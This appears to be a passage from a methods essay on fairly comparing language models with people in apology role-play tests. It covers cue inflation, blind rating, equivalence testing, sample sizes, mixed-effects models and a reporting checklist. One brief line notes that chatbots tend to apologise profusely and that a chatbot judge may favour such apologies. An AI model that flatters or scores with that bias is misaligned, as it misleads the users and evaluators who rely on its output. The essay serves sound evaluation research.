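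Reusing human scores from an earlier study is risky even when the test items are identical. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave models 520 questions about irony, indirect requests and similar remarks. Some prompts began with a summary of a theory of how people understand implied meanings. With these summaries, GPT-4o scored higher than people, but the human scores came from a 2023 paper, so those people had not read the summaries. The study achieved its main aim of showing that the summaries help models, with gains of up to 9.6 percentage points. However, it can't show whether GPT-4o would still outscore people who had read the same summaries.

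In the library study, each person should write dialogues for several scenarios but see each scenario only once, because writing the library call without a cue would affect how they then write it with one. The evaluator should randomly assign a last line to each scenario a person sees, so that every version reaches a similar mix of people. The model should get a new chat for each dialogue. The report should also say which population the people represent. Ivanova warns against treating one group as universal, and British students and their grandparents may expect different apologies.

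### Blind raters and separate scores

Raters should see the scenario and the dialogue but not the last line of the prompt, and they shouldn't know who or what wrote the dialogue. Ideally, each rater sees only one dialogue per scenario, since comparing several side by side makes it easier to spot the one that differs. Using equal numbers of human and generated dialogues keeps raters from concluding that most are artificial. If the study also asks raters to guess the source, that question should come after all the ratings.

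A study like this produces hundreds of dialogues, so an evaluator may want to use a model as the rater. Ivanova warns that items that are hard for the model under test may also be hard for the judge, and recommends at least using a different kind of model and checking its scores against people's. Many chatbots tend to apologise profusely, and a chatbot judge may also favour profuse apologies in its scoring.

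The study needs at least two scores, because a writer can recognise the caller's annoyance and still word the apology badly.

To test inference, the evaluator asks the writer a few open questions about what happened, how each person feels and what the speaker owes the caller. These questions must come after the dialogue is written, because asking "How does she feel?" beforehand would be a cue. In the cued conditions, the answers mainly show whether the writer read the last line of the prompt.

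Raters judge the wording of the speaker's apology separately from the caller's lines. A scale running from "far too little" through "about right" to "far too much" is better than one running from bad to good, because it distinguishes a curt apology from a grovelling one. A model that grovels half the time and is rude the other half could average "about right", so the evaluator should report how far the apologies fall from the middle as well as the average.

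A model can score well on inference and still write a poor apology. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested up to 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as both judges and writers. The models were often better at judging whether a reply had rejected a false assumption than at rejecting one themselves, for example by pointing out that France has no king when asked how old the current one is. Many showed a similar gap on the study's other tasks.

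Sieker and Zarrieß also calculated how far good judgement on an item predicts good production on the same item:

Difference = P(good production, if the judgement was right) − P(good production, if the judgement was wrong)

Applied to the library study, suppose a model apologises well in 90% of the dialogues where it later identifies the caller's annoyance and in 30% of those where it doesn't. The difference is 60 percentage points, so the apologies seem to depend on understanding her. If the figures are 70% and 65%, the model apologises about as well whether or not it understands her, probably out of habit. (This is only a correlation, since some scenarios may be easier in both respects.)

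It would be safer to measure inference in two formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. In some cases, tests with the same format agreed with each other more than tests of the same concept did. One popular measure of social bias ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. A test of apologies could similarly measure general writing skill. One sign would be that it ranked models in the same order as a test of business letters but in a different order from the inference questions.

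### Why "no significant difference" isn't parity

When an ordinary significance test finds no difference, the groups may be equal, or the study may be too small to tell.

Suppose 20 ratings of a model's apologies average 3.7 and 20 ratings of people's apologies average 4.2, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average) of 1 in each group. The p-value is about 0.12, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the estimated difference is half a point in people's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 points in the model's favor to 1.14 points in people's favor. Treating this result as parity would reward small studies, because they are less likely to detect a real difference. Chen and colleagues inferred parity in this way for five of their six ratings.

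Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, so that researchers have to show that any difference is small:

1. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. This example uses 0.3 points, roughly what would result if three raters in ten gave one group a single point more.
2. They test whether the data rule out the model being worse than people by 0.3 points or more.
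3. They test whether the data rule out the model being better by 0.3 points or more.
4. They claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. An interval from −0.1 to 0.2 would support parity. An interval from −0.5 to 0.1 would be inconclusive, even though an ordinary test would find no significant difference. An interval from −0.2 to −0.05 would mean the model is worse, but by too little to matter.

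Statistics can't determine whether 0.3 is the right margin. The pilot could help by showing how much lower people rate an apology that they would be unhappy to receive. Choosing the margin in advance matters most, because almost any result supports equivalence if the margin is wide enough.

An evaluator can also estimate how large an effect the data still allow. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, does this with a Bayesian analysis after every test of accuracy that finds no effect.

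### How many ratings it takes

The number of ratings needed depends on the standard deviation, σ, and on the margin or effect size, δ. These calculations assume independent ratings, σ = 1 and δ = 0.3. The target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the study reaches the right conclusion.

To show that two groups are equivalent when their true difference is zero, the number of ratings per group is

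n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ δ² = 2 × 8.57 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 191

The 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold for each test. The 1.282 comes from the power, which is set so that each test has only a 10% chance of failing, since both have to succeed.

To detect inflation of 0.3 points, the number of ratings in each of the four cells (model or human, cued or uncued) is

n = 4σ² × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ δ² = 4 × 7.85 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 349

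The formula starts with 4 instead of 2 because inflation combines four averages, each with its own random error. The other numbers differ because this is an ordinary two-sided test. The same methods give the rest of the table:

| Aim | Ratings per group or cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.3 between model and people | 175 | 350 |
| Show that model and people are within 0.3 | 191 | 382 |
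| Detect inflation of 0.3 | 349 | 1,396 |
| Show that inflation is within 0.3 of zero | 381 | 1,524 |

Testing for inflation therefore takes about four times as many ratings as testing for a simple difference. If each rater scored nine dialogues, as in the ChatGPT study, 1,396 ratings would take about 155 raters instead of 38. Adding the placebo and the mismatched cue would double the number of cells. A narrower equivalence margin also requires more ratings, with 762 per group needed to show equivalence within 0.15 points.

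Chen and colleagues' study was large enough to make an equivalence test worth trying. Their raters made 354 evaluations, in bundles of one human-written and two generated conversations, so about 118 were of human writing and 236 of ChatGPT's. For comparing the two, that is about as informative as 157 of each. If the ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, the study would have had roughly a 69% chance of showing equivalence within 0.3 points when there was no true difference. However, the ratings weren't independent, and the result would have applied only to conversations generated with the cue.

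### Repeated scenarios and raters

Independence is the weak point of all these numbers. If ten people rate the same apology, they are partly responding to the same good or bad sentence, so the tenth rating adds less than the first did. A standard correction is

Effective number = ratings ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of ratings per dialogue and r is the correlation between ratings of the same dialogue. With 190 ratings, ten per dialogue and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 190 ÷ 3.7, or about 51. An evaluator who needed 191 independent ratings and collected these would have barely a quarter of what they thought.

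A mixed-effects model can take account of such repetition. It is an equation that estimates the effects the researcher cares about together with the variation between scenarios, raters and writers:

Rating = b₀ + b₁ × model + b₂ × cue + b₃ × (model × cue) + scenario + rater + writer + error

"Model" is 1 for a language model and 0 for a person, and "cue" is 1 if the prompt had the cue and 0 if it didn't. With the invented scores, b₀ is 4.1 (people's score without the cue), b₁ is −0.7 (the model's shortfall without the cue), b₂ is 0.1 (people's gain from the cue) and b₃ is 0.7 (the inflation). The scenario, rater and writer terms account for differences in how hard the situations are, how harsh the raters are and how well people write apologies.

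The equation should also let the cue's effect differ between scenarios. Suppose the cue inflates scores a lot when the model apologizes for a forgotten meeting but only a little when it apologizes for a broken cup, and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.4 points across scenarios. With only eight apology scenarios, this variation alone makes the average effect uncertain by about ±0.33 points, however many raters take part. With 40 scenarios, the uncertainty falls to about ±0.13. Once each dialogue has a few ratings, writing more scenarios is usually a better use of money than hiring more raters.

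The number of scenarios matters only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set while it remains uncertain whether they differ on all similar questions. Someone who writes that a model "can apologise like a person" is making a claim about all similar scenarios.

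An evaluator can also use mixed-effects models to find where the variation comes from. In an example from *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about logical fallacies. They tended to get a particular table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers to the same fallacy question varied more. In a test of apologies, the first pattern would suggest that a model doesn't understand certain situations, and the second that it writes apologies unreliably. The evaluator needs several dialogues from the model for each scenario to tell these patterns apart.

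Evaluators rarely do any of this. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that ignoring the layered structure of test data can make models look more or less capable than they are.

Five-point ratings also need a statistical model that treats the points as ordered categories without assuming equal steps between them, such as the cumulative link mixed model that *Quality Without Usefulness* uses for its ratings of confidence. The step from "somewhat" to "mostly appropriate" may not be the same size as the step from "mostly" to "fully", and people who already score near five have little room to gain from a cue. If inflation appears in the plain averages but disappears in this analysis, it may have come from the limit at the top of the scale.

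### Identical or equivalent instructions?

Published guidance disagrees about whether people and models should get the same prompt.

Ivanova's default is to test people and models under the same conditions. If people need instructions, the model should get them too. A model with human-level ability should also manage without examples in its prompt if people manage without practice. Researchers may depart from this default, but they have to justify the difference and point it out.

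Millière and Rathkopf want the test to make similar incidental demands on people and models. This can require different prompts, because identical wording can be harder for one group for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. They cite a dispute over puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Models did much worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet, which some took as a failure of analogical reasoning. Others replied that the new version required counting letter positions, which hampered models more than people. Ying and colleagues add that a task that is realistic for a person may not be realistic for an AI system, and they say it is an open question how to establish realism for both.

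Both views allow small changes like Chen and colleagues' swap of "sentences" for "turns", but they differ over giving the model a sample dialogue. On Ivanova's view, a model falls short of people if it needs the sample and they don't, whereas on Millière and Rathkopf's view, the sample may only give the model what people already know about such tests.

The practical solution is to run both versions, using the identical prompt for the main result and a prompt adapted to each group for a second one. If the results agree, the dispute over which prompt to use doesn't matter for this study. If the model reaches parity only with the adapted prompt, readers can see exactly what adaptation that required.

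The attitude cue shouldn't count as an adaptation, though. A useful rule is that a line adapts the task if it can stay the same in every scenario. "Write a dialogue, not a story" works equally well for the library call, the loud music and an unwanted invitation, so it can't reveal which attitude any of them requires. "Apologetic" suits only some of them, so someone has to judge each situation before adding it. The rule requires a mixture of speech acts, since in a test of only apologies even "be contrite" could stay the same throughout.

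### A reporting checklist

Bean and colleagues suggest publishing a completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item the researchers skipped. For a role-play comparison, it could be as short as this:

- The claim: voicing an attitude, finding one, or serving as a practice partner
- Every prompt in full, exactly as each group saw it, including the last line
- Any difference between the two groups' instructions, and the reason for it
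- Where the scenarios came from, and which ones the researchers used to develop the prompts
- Model versions, dates, settings and reasoning allowance
- Who the human writers and raters were, how the researchers recruited them, and what help they could use
- What the raters knew about the source and the cue
- Separate scores for inference and wording, with and without the cue, for people and for each model
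- The equivalence margin, the planned sample size and the date on which the researchers fixed them
- Inflation with a confidence interval, from an analysis that allows for repeated scenarios, raters and writers
- Results for every paraphrase of the cue, including the ones that didn't work
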